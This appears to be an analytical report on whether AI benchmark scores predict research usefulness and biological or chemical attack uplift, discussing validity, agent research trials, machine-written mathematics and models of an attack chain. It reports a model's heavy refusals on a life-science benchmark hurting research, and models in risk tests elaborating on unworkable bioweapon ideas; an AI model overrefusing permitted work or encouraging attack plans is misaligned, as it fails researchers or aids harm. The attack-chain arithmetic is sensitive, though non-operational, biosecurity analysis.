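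The experts also seem to have given a test score a great deal of weight. Their median estimate was 1.5% for a high VCT score, but 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. The difference may be noise in a panel of 46. Still, one would expect a real laboratory ability to raise the estimate by clearly more than a high score on questions meant to indicate it, unless the experts thought such a score would also mean more help for skilled attackers.

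A later survey gives another reason for caution, since o3's VCT score doesn't seem to have raised forecasters' risk estimates fivefold. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was still 0.3%, although o3 had matched the best virologists some months earlier. However, these were different forecasters, many of whom may not have known about the VCT result, and the definition of an outbreak included any that caused $1 trillion in damage.

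These forecasters lowered their median estimate to 0.2% after learning that a trial had found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. They raised it to 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with a model completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of those without. A hypothetical fivefold improvement in laboratory work thus moved this panel less than a hypothetical test score had moved the earlier one. If the two panels are at all comparable, the earlier experts were probably giving VCT too much weight.

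### Construct validity

Whether a score supports either reading depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can look for several kinds of evidence:

- Convergent validity means that tests of one ability agree. If VCT and ProtocolQA both measure laboratory troubleshooting, they should rank models in much the same order.
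- Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities come apart. If VCT measures skill in virology specifically, its ranking of models should differ from that of a law exam.
- Predictive validity means that the score forecasts the outcome people care about. Models with higher VCT scores should help people get more experiments to work.

Astra's results raise a small doubt about convergence. Before any adjustment for refusals, it beat the expert threshold on VCT by about 25 points and fell about 13 points short of the one on ProtocolQA, although OpenAI uses both to measure troubleshooting. Different experts took the two tests, and a single model can't show whether the tests rank models in the same order. But the VCT result alone would give a very different impression of Astra's abilities than the ProtocolQA result alone.

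Benchmark makers often provide little evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced language-model benchmarks or substantially changed existing ones. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers were fairly generous about what counted, accepting, for example, a suggestion that a benchmark's design better captured what users wanted. About 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, the basic check of convergence. About 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well.

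The review covered papers up to 2024, so it left out HLE and VCT. VCT would have compared well with most of the 445 papers reviewed, because its questions come from real laboratory work and it has a human baseline, which only 32.4% of the papers reported. But neither feature shows that a VCT score predicts what happens in a laboratory.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergence and discrimination. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each claims to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. They then set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. If knowledge and reasoning are different abilities, a model's rank on one reasoning test should match its rank on other reasoning tests better than its rank on knowledge tests, but often it didn't. Among the capability tests,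 only summarisation was distinct from the rest.

They also checked whether one underlying ability could predict models' answers to two tests as well as two separate abilities could. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For pairs of knowledge and reasoning tests, using two abilities improved accuracy by only 0.011. The improvement was 0.062 when one test measured how often models refuse harmful requests and the other how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones, so the method can detect when two tests measure different abilities.

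Scoring format also affected the rankings, mainly because tests that use a model as the judge tended to produce similar rankings. The format was a better predictor of how similar two rankings were than the concept the tests were meant to measure. VCT and short-answer ProtocolQA could therefore produce different rankings because of their formats, even if both measure troubleshooting.

None of the study's eleven concepts is hazardous scientific knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether WMDP or VCT scores can be distinguished from GPQA scores. But if even knowledge and reasoning tests rank models in much the same order, two sets of biology questions probably do too.

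### The argument from general ability

A likely explanation is that models differ mainly in general ability, with larger and newer models doing better at almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found one dominant factor behind them, which appeared to be a proxy for model size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison between concepts doesn't correct for such a factor.

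General ability makes it hard to interpret the fact that science scores and hazard scores have risen together. Suppose that, across many models, a science test and a hazard test each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and that nothing else connects them. The correlation between the two tests is then the product:

r(S,H) = r(S,G) × r(H,G) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

General ability alone could produce a correlation of 0.81 between science and hazard scores, so that correlation is not strong evidence that scientific skill brings dangerous skill with it. If both scores have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the same assumptions, a tax law test would also have a correlation of 0.81 with the hazard test, even though knowing tax law doesn't make anyone dangerous.

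To look for a special link, researchers can remove the influence of general ability and see what correlation remains:

remaining correlation = (r(S,H) − r(S,G) × r(H,G)) / √((1 − r(S,G)²)(1 − r(H,G)²))

With both tests at 0.9, the bottom of the fraction is 0.19. The result is very sensitive to the correlation between the tests:

| Correlation between the science and hazard tests | Correlation that remains |
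|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.58 |
| 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 |

In the first row, models that are better at science than their general ability would suggest tend to score lower on the hazard test, while in the last two rows they tend to score higher. All four cases would look much the same on a chart of scores over time, with both lines going up, so the joint rise can't show how closely usefulness and danger are linked.

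Measuring the remaining correlation would take many models. With 50, the margin of error would be almost 0.3 in either direction, so the study could detect a strong correlation but would often miss a weak one. The true margin would be wider because models from the same developer resemble each other.

A correlation of 0.81 also allows large differences in hazard scores between models with similar science scores. The science score accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in hazard scores. If hazard scores have a standard deviation of ten points across all models, they will still have a standard deviation of about six among models with identical science scores. A GPQA score is therefore too rough a guide to a particular model's hazard score, and a developer has to run the hazard test to find out.

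### Whether usefulness and danger are one ability

One could reply that scientific ability and danger can't be separated here. A person who wants to know why a cell culture died needs the same answer whatever they plan to do with the cells. VCT covers only standard techniques, and most biologists would also like help with troubleshooting, which OpenAI considers a major obstacle for novice attackers. On this view, general ability is what makes a model both useful and dangerous, so removing it from the analysis removes what the analysis was meant to measure.

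This is probably right about troubleshooting advice. It is less convincing about overall usefulness and danger, which also depend on who gets the advice and what else they need. An experienced research group can act on a good answer straight away, while a novice may lack the skill or equipment to use it. But the researchers could have asked a colleague, so the novice may gain more from the answer. The same ability could therefore be very useful and pose little danger, or the reverse.

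Hazardous factual knowledge may be easier to separate from a model's other abilities than troubleshooting skill is. Ho and Berg note that WMDP was designed to help develop methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous information. Such methods are worthwhile only if a model can lose that information and keep most of its other abilities.

More correlations would help somewhat. Researchers could give many models several science tests and several hazard tests in the same format, then remove the effect of general ability from the scores, as Desai and colleagues suggest for future work. If the hazard scores still correlated more strongly with one another than with the science scores, the hazard tests would be measuring something distinct.

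Changing a model would be more informative, because its size and most of its training would stay the same. A developer could make a model unlearn hazardous material, or leave the material out of its training, and then run both kinds of test. If the hazard scores fell sharply while the science scores stayed about the same, the two kinds of score would be separable to that extent. If both fell, the result would be harder to interpret, since the method might have been too crude to remove only the hazardous material.

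Neither approach would establish predictive validity, which requires comparing scores with outcomes outside the test. Researchers would have to give models with clearly different scores to working scientists and to novices, and see whether each group's results improved with the score. A trial that compares people using a single set of models with people using only the internet can show whether those models help, but not whether a higher score means more help. A rise in VCT scores would be mostly good news if higher-scoring models helped scientists much more than novices, but both good and bad news if they helped the two groups about equally.

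If hazardous ability can be separated from scientific ability, developers can remove much of it and leave scientists with a model that is nearly as useful. Otherwise, they have to decide which users and requests to trust, and some legitimate research will suffer. Claude Fable's refusals on LifeSciBench suggest that the harm to research can be large.

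## Why answering questions is a weak stand-in for doing research

A chemist who can answer every question in a graduate exam still has most of a research project ahead of her. The argument that question scores are a weak guide to research usefulness rests on what exams leave out, and it has five premises:

1. Someone has already chosen the benchmark question, while a researcher has to find a problem worth working on.
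2. The question is already precise, while a researcher has to turn a vague interest into something testable.
3. The question writer knows the answer, while nobody yet knows the answer to a research question.
4. A marker can check the answer quickly, while a research result may take months to check.
5. The examinee only has to write an answer, while a researcher also has to design and run the work, notice when it is failing, and judge whether the result is any good.

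These premises describe GPQA, HLE and VCT fairly well. HLE's makers warn that a high score would not show a capacity for autonomous research. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which presents a test made of unsolved problems in theoretical science, says that several tests with known answers measure "demanding prerequisites for research".

By themselves, though, the premises show only that an exam and a research project are different tasks. A test can predict something it doesn't resemble, as when doctors use a cholesterol test to estimate the risk of a heart attack. The argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that models with higher question scores are not reliably better at the rest of research. There is some reason to doubt this premise, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

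### How well the premises hold

Benchmarks test models on questions chosen in advance, which matters most if a model is to do research alone. Many human researchers work on problems that someone else picked, such as doctoral students whose supervisors give them a topic. A model that could solve problems but not find them would still help any scientist with more good ideas than time.

Exam questions are more precise than most research questions, and this difference is hard to remove. A research question can fit in one sentence and leave nearly every decision open, such as which data to use, what to compare and how much evidence is enough. Whoever writes an exam question makes those decisions for the examinee. Mathematics is a partial exception, because an open problem can be completely precise.

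Benchmark questions have known answers, so a model can succeed by finding or remembering them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found published work that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, didn't know about. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics. Models have since solved previously unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the unit distance problem, also posed by Erdős, as an example of a significant autonomous contribution by AI.

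How long it takes to check a research result depends heavily on the field. Even in mathematics, reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. In June 2026 the organisers of First Proof, a contest in which models attempt research-level mathematics problems, sped this up by paying experts to meet and review the models' answers over two days. In laboratory science, the only real check may be to repeat the experiment.

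The fifth premise gives the argument most of its force, because no answer key covers running a project or noticing that it has gone wrong.

### What instant answers would save

Suppose looking up and reasoning out answers takes 20% of a project's time, and a model makes this part instant. The other 80% takes as long as before, so the project runs only 1.25 times as fast. A two-year project would finish about five months early.

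The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the project's time that the model affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of time spent on answers | Speed-up if answers come 10 times faster | Speed-up if answers are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
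| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The 20% is an illustration, and the real share will vary a lot between projects. The table shows that a researcher in the top row has little to gain from a faster or slightly better question-answerer, because the delays come from other parts of the work. In the bottom row, going from answers that are ten times faster to instant answers nearly triples the overall speed.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, so it could underestimate or overestimate the speed-up. Good answers might prevent experiments that were never going to work. If avoiding those experiments removed a quarter of the remaining 80% of the work, the project would take 60% of its original time and run 1.67 times as fast. Bad answers would add work. If checking the model's answers took a quarter of the time saved, the speed-up would fall from 1.25 to about 1.18. An exam score gives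 some idea of how often the answers are right, but not of how many experiments they would prevent.

### Question scores beside scores on research tasks

OpenAI researchers built *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with one track of exam questions and another of research tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Medallists and coaches from the international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad track. Doctoral candidates and more senior scientists wrote the Research track, whose open-ended problems represent parts of a research project. The public set has 100 Olympiad questions with short answers and 60 Research tasks, each with a 10-point marking scheme.

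GPT-5.2 led on both tracks, with 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research. OpenAI gives the same model's GPQA score as 92%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports how other models did:

| Model | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |

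GPT-5.2's drop from 77% to 25% supports the argument less strongly than it appears to, because the tracks differ in difficulty and marking as well as in how closely they resemble research. An olympiad coach could presumably write exam questions hard enough that GPT-5.2 scored 25%, without making them any more like research.

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which counts against the sixth premise. The Olympiad scores could have been used to predict which models would do better on the Research tasks, though not how badly all of them would do. Four models are too few to be sure, particularly as GPT-4o is so far behind that almost any test would put it last. GPT-5 also tied with the newer GPT-5.2 on Research, while GPT-5.1, released between them, scored only about 19%. With 60 tasks, the standard error at a score of 25% is more than five points, so GPT-5.1's lower score could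 be due to chance.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. Even a much higher score would not show how well a model does research, because the Research tasks are written problems that a scientist has already chosen and defined.

The newest models can have similar question scores but differ widely in practical work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's launch results, but Astra was far ahead on the computer-based tasks of Terminal-Bench Science. Its lead was only slight in biology and chemistry.

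GPQA is a weak stand-in for research partly because it is saturated. It might have predicted research performance quite well among the weaker models of 2023 and 2024, whose scores were further apart.

### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the fifth premise. It tested agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser and a command line. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference. They had spent months on the same question, and the agent couldn't look up their findings because the paper was not public.

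Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting shifts in the character of the data fed to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for processors, and full access to a computer and the web.

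The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, fixed broken processor setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Human help with this work was limited to things like supplying passwords and patching a bug in the agent software. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from the model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded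 that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents also had AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the weaknesses that the human authors later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They had more than half of their model budget left at the end, but neither started again with a different approach.

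This result shows unusually clearly how answering questions differs from doing research. When asked what was wrong with a paper, the models gave reasonable answers, but the agents did not act on those answers as a good researcher would. However, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive, because both papers deserved rejection.

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, also attempted the data-change question. It found a realistic dataset, which the Claude agents had mostly failed to do, but otherwise made similar mistakes. It spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly or writing it up.

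Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A software fault made one Claude agent restart its session 14 times and the other five times. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 from confident graders are well below the borderline cases on which committees tend to differ, so better grading probably wouldn't reverse the verdicts.

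An agent can be useful even if its paper is rejected. If engineering takes 60% of a machine-learning project and an agent can do all of it quickly, the project could run up to 2.5 times as fast, with a person making the decisions the agents made badly. The results are therefore strong evidence against handing these models a whole project, but only weak evidence against using them for much of the work.

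### Mathematics as the hard case

The argument that answering questions is a weak stand-in for doing research is hardest to make in mathematics, where a written answer is close to being the research itself. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If high question scores correlate with research ability in any field, they should in mathematics.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics questions with answers that a program can check. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part. The same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported results for Astra and four other models on problems without known answers. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 problems that Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on his website. A model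 had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It got one attempt per problem, and each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other models solved none.

Several differences between the two tests could explain the fall from 97.6% to 3%, so it doesn't establish that answering hard questions has little to do with solving open problems. Bloom chose problems that had defeated mathematicians, so besides lacking known answers, they are probably much harder than the Tier 4 questions. The models also had to write their proofs in Lean, which can be a huge job in itself. An OpenAI model's ordinary proof settling the unit distance problem took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore have found the key idea for one of the 68 problems and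 still scored zero on it.

A larger budget helped somewhat. In further attempts that don't count towards the score, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one in only two of four tries and two others in one of three tries each, so a single attempt is a rather noisy measure of what a model can do. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

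The 3% soon stopped being a good guide. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, counting solutions from any source. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### How the 722 manuscripts have fared

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 (roughly 234, or about 6% of the problems attempted) and solutions to special cases for another 27%. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. This range includes Epoch AI's limit of $300 per problem, so a bigger budget per result may not be the main reason OpenAI's model did better than Astra.

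The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had expanded its tests on such problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated. The near-perfect question scores and the hundreds of claimed research results came within weeks of each other, though from different models. The results claimed in October would have surprised anyone who had dismissed the question scores as irrelevant to research.

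OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

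Few withdrawals in two months is mildly encouraging, but it would be better evidence if many people had checked the proofs. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same point about ten results from Astra that OpenAI had released in the summer, and added that a mathematician has to judge whether a result matters. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for the new results matched the original problems.

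In September, OpenAI published its best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper. Mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper are therefore studying an argument that the computer never checked.

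Readers also have trouble following the papers. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, and that an expert couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) agrees that mathematicians have yet to fully understand the proofs. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas once they understood them.

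Suppose finding a proof takes a year and checking it takes six months. A model that finds proofs instantly cuts the total from 18 months to six, which is three times as fast. Any further speedup requires faster checking, and long machine-written papers may slow it down. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

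It isn't clear how much the model contributed to finding the problems. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If they are right, the model did some of the choosing that, under the first premise, only researchers do. Sutherland also told the magazine that claims about a single agent solving a problem in one go remain unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results.

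Evidence from mathematics therefore weakens the argument considerably but doesn't refute it. Models with very high question scores can now produce what appear to be real research results, but only on a minority of the problems they attempt. People still do much of the work of checking these results and nearly all of the work of understanding them.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

Biologists cannot replace an experiment with a proof. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that researchers in mathematics and physics can often evaluate an idea without physical experiments, while progress in biology "runs through the lab". It describes a collaboration with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that shows what a model can do when a laboratory is ready to carry out its instructions.

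*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes an attempt to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture that contains the machinery of cells but no living cells. It reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous state of the art and a 27% higher yield per litre. The system ran 36,000 experiments over six months and brought the cost down to $422 per gram, according to R&D World.

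GPT-5 analysed the data, proposed hypotheses and designed the next experiments. Ginkgo's machines then handled the liquids, incubated the mixtures and measured the results. According to ManufacturingTomorrow, GPT-5 had internet access, data analysis software, the results of earlier rounds and a preprint describing the state of the art. People had set the goal and built the laboratory, which must have taken far longer than writing a prompt, but they intervened very little in the experiments.

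GPT-5 interpreted new results here and changed its plans in response, which a benchmark doesn't test, according to the fifth premise. The same model scored 25% on FrontierScience's Research tasks. A model that scores low on written research problems can evidently still do useful laboratory research under the right conditions.

Those conditions were favourable, though, and made the project resemble a benchmark in some ways. The goal was precise, since a mixture either produced cheaper protein or it didn't. The machines could measure the result quickly because the test protein glows. A bad idea used up only one of 36,000 experiments, so the model could be wrong very often without ruining the project. Most biological questions have no single number to improve, and many involve cells or animals that take weeks to respond.

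The 40% figure also doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed, because it compares the final mixture with the best one already published. A team of biochemists, or an ordinary optimisation program, might have found a similar improvement with the same machines and 36,000 experiments. Since the figure comes from a single model, it also can't show whether a model with higher question scores would have done better, which is what the sixth premise is about.

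The project took six rounds of about a month each. If GPT-5's analysis had taken two days of each month, instant analysis would have shortened the project by only about 7%. Faster machines, or better choices that eliminated a round, would have saved more time.

### How far the argument holds in each field

Question scores should be most informative where research produces text that is easy to check, and pure mathematics comes closest to this. If a model scores 97.6% on Tier 4, a mathematician has good reason to try it on an open problem, especially one that is easy to state in Lean, but less reason to expect a proof she can follow.

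Kirgis and colleagues list several machine learning projects in which agents beat human baselines at tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model more quickly. A program can score each attempt, so an agent can try many ideas and keep what works. No program can score a task that requires deciding what would count as a convincing answer, and on such tasks the same kind of agent wrote papers that experts rejected. Skill at closed questions is probably a better guide to the first kind of work than to the second, even though both are done entirely on a computer.

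Theoretical physics and computational chemistry probably fall in between. Other people can check a derivation or rerun a simulation, so a model that is good at exam problems should be a real help with both. Experimenters still have to test whether the theory describes nature.

Answering questions is weakest as a stand-in for research in laboratory biology and chemistry, where a researcher has to run experiments to find out whether an answer was right. A high score on questions in these fields is some evidence that a model can suggest explanations and plan experiments. How much that helps depends on what takes up the researcher's time. A good answer may save weeks for a biologist who has the data and can't decide between three explanations, but it saves almost no time for one who is waiting for cells to grow.

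## Why answering questions is a weak stand-in for carrying out an attack

To carry out a biological or chemical attack, someone has to plan it, acquire materials, produce the weapon and deliver it, all while avoiding detection. Expert-question benchmarks cover only some of these steps. GPQA and HLE cover general science that a planner might draw on. VCT covers the kind of troubleshooting someone would need if production went wrong, but its makers left out material they thought too hazardous. None of the three is designed to test help with acquiring materials, delivering a weapon or avoiding detection.

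Expert-question benchmarks test even the planning of an attack only partly. Exam questions usually start from a sound premise, whereas an attacker may start from a bad idea. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that when experts put unworkable ideas to Anthropic's models in risk tests, the models often encouraged and elaborated on them instead of suggesting alternatives. A model could therefore score very well on expert questions and still judge plans poorly.

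An exam that covers one step of an attack could still matter a great deal if help with that step changes the outcome. That depends on how the steps combine.

### Two models of the chain

The simplest model treats the steps as independent and assumes that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of carrying out the whole attack is then the product of the chances for each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

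Suppose the chance of success is 20% for planning, 50% for acquiring, 30% for producing and 20% for delivering, with each figure already allowing for the risk of getting caught at that step. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 0.6%. If an AI model raises the chance for planning from 20% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 2.4%.

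About 98 attempts in 100 would still fail, but the chance of success is four times what it was. If 50 groups tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.3 to 1.2. The factor of four doesn't depend on how hard the other steps are. If the chance of successful delivery were 0.02 instead of 0.2, both expected numbers would be ten times smaller and their ratio would be the same.

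In the bottleneck model, the weakest step sets the limit:

P = min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

This would be right if groups differed only in general competence, so that any group able to do the hardest step could also do the rest. With the same four numbers, the overall chance would then be 20%. Raising the chance of success at planning to 0.8 wouldn't change that, because four in five groups still couldn't deliver the weapon.

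| Help from an AI model | Product model | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 20% |
| Planning raised to 0.8 | 2.4% | 20% |
| Planning raised to 0.8, producing to 0.6 | 4.8% | 20% |
| Planning and delivering both raised to 0.8 | 9.6% | 30% |
| Every step except delivering made certain | 20% | 20% |

The two models start from very different levels of risk. Someone who believes in a bottleneck can still put the overall chance at only 0.6%, but must then believe that a single step is that hard.

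### What "knowledge is not the bottleneck" assumes

In the product model, the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, so improving any step that could fail raises the overall chance in proportion. Sceptics often argue that knowledge is not the bottleneck because the physical steps are the hard ones. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that an AI model that answers questions changes little.

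Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall, and concludes that the odds stay extremely low even if a model helps with some of them. The arithmetic is right, and it shows that an unskilled attacker is unlikely to succeed. But making one of the seven steps certain doubles the overall chance to 1.6%, and making three certain raises it to about 6%. To show that help with knowledge makes little difference to the risk, the sceptic needs something like the bottleneck model.

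The two models differ in how many groups would fail only at planning, which are the only groups that planning advice could help succeed. If the steps are independent, 3% of groups would succeed at acquiring, producing and delivering. Four-fifths of those, or 2.4% of all groups, would fail only at planning. Raising the chance of success at planning to 0.8 would let three-quarters of them succeed, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.8 percentage points. In the bottleneck model, any group able to deliver a weapon is also able to plan, so better planning produces no gain.

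A sceptic could also argue that planning was already easy. If search engines had raised the chance of planning successfully to 0.8 before chatbots existed, even a perfect model could raise the overall chance of success by only a quarter. Olvera comes close to this argument in *Tacit Knowledge* when she writes that finding instructions isn't the hard part. Alternatively, the sceptic could argue that some later step might be close to impossible without a state's support, so the overall chance would stay close to zero even if it quadrupled. Either argument works in the product model too, but each needs its own evidence beyond the claim that laboratory work is hard.

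Under the product model, a little help with every step can also raise the overall chance more than a lot of help with one. If an AI model raised each of the four chances by half, the overall chance would rise about fivefold, compared with fourfold if planning alone went from 0.2 to 0.8. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents could carry out initial interactions with specialised biological software, which suggests that help won't always be limited to answering questions.

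Researchers could test whether failures cluster as the bottleneck model implies. Suppose the same people attempt three laboratory tasks, and half complete one, 40% another and 30% the third. If success on each task is independent of success on the others, about 6% should complete all three. If only general competence matters, 30% should. The real figure would probably fall somewhere between, and the closer it was to 30%, the more the failures would be concentrated in the same people.

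Nobody can collect such data for the whole chain. Hindustan Times notes that developing parts of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, and that no study has assessed whether AI could help sustain production for long enough to make a weapon at scale. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, observes that most people don't want to commit terrorism, so the small number of attacks doesn't show which step would have stopped those who tried. The best remaining evidence is the record of past weapons programmes, and people who have studied it usually name tacit knowledge as the main obstacle.

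### Tacit knowledge in past weapons programmes

Explicit knowledge is what a person can put into words or symbols and send to someone else. Tacit knowledge, in a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The "perhaps" matters, because the term covers quite different things. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article from SecureBio, list three kinds that earlier researchers distinguished:

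- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, or already has, but that usually stays unspoken or hard to find.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like knowing how to ride a bicycle.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members work together, so that no single member has all of it.

The quoted definition comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi. They argue that so much of the skill of designing nuclear weapons is tacit that the weapons could be "uninvented", at least in a qualified sense, if a generation of designers died without passing it on. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent much of the technology instead of copying it.

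Mackenzie and Spinardi's best-known evidence comes from other countries' attempts to copy the American atomic bomb. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts how a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the original, and it ended up with a noticeably different design.

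These cases don't fully isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union's four years also include the time it took to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. Dennis gives a better comparison, from inside the United States, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything the first laboratory had written down. Their first two tests failed badly. But Dennis adds that they were trying new materials and quite different designs, so they might have had trouble even with more experience.

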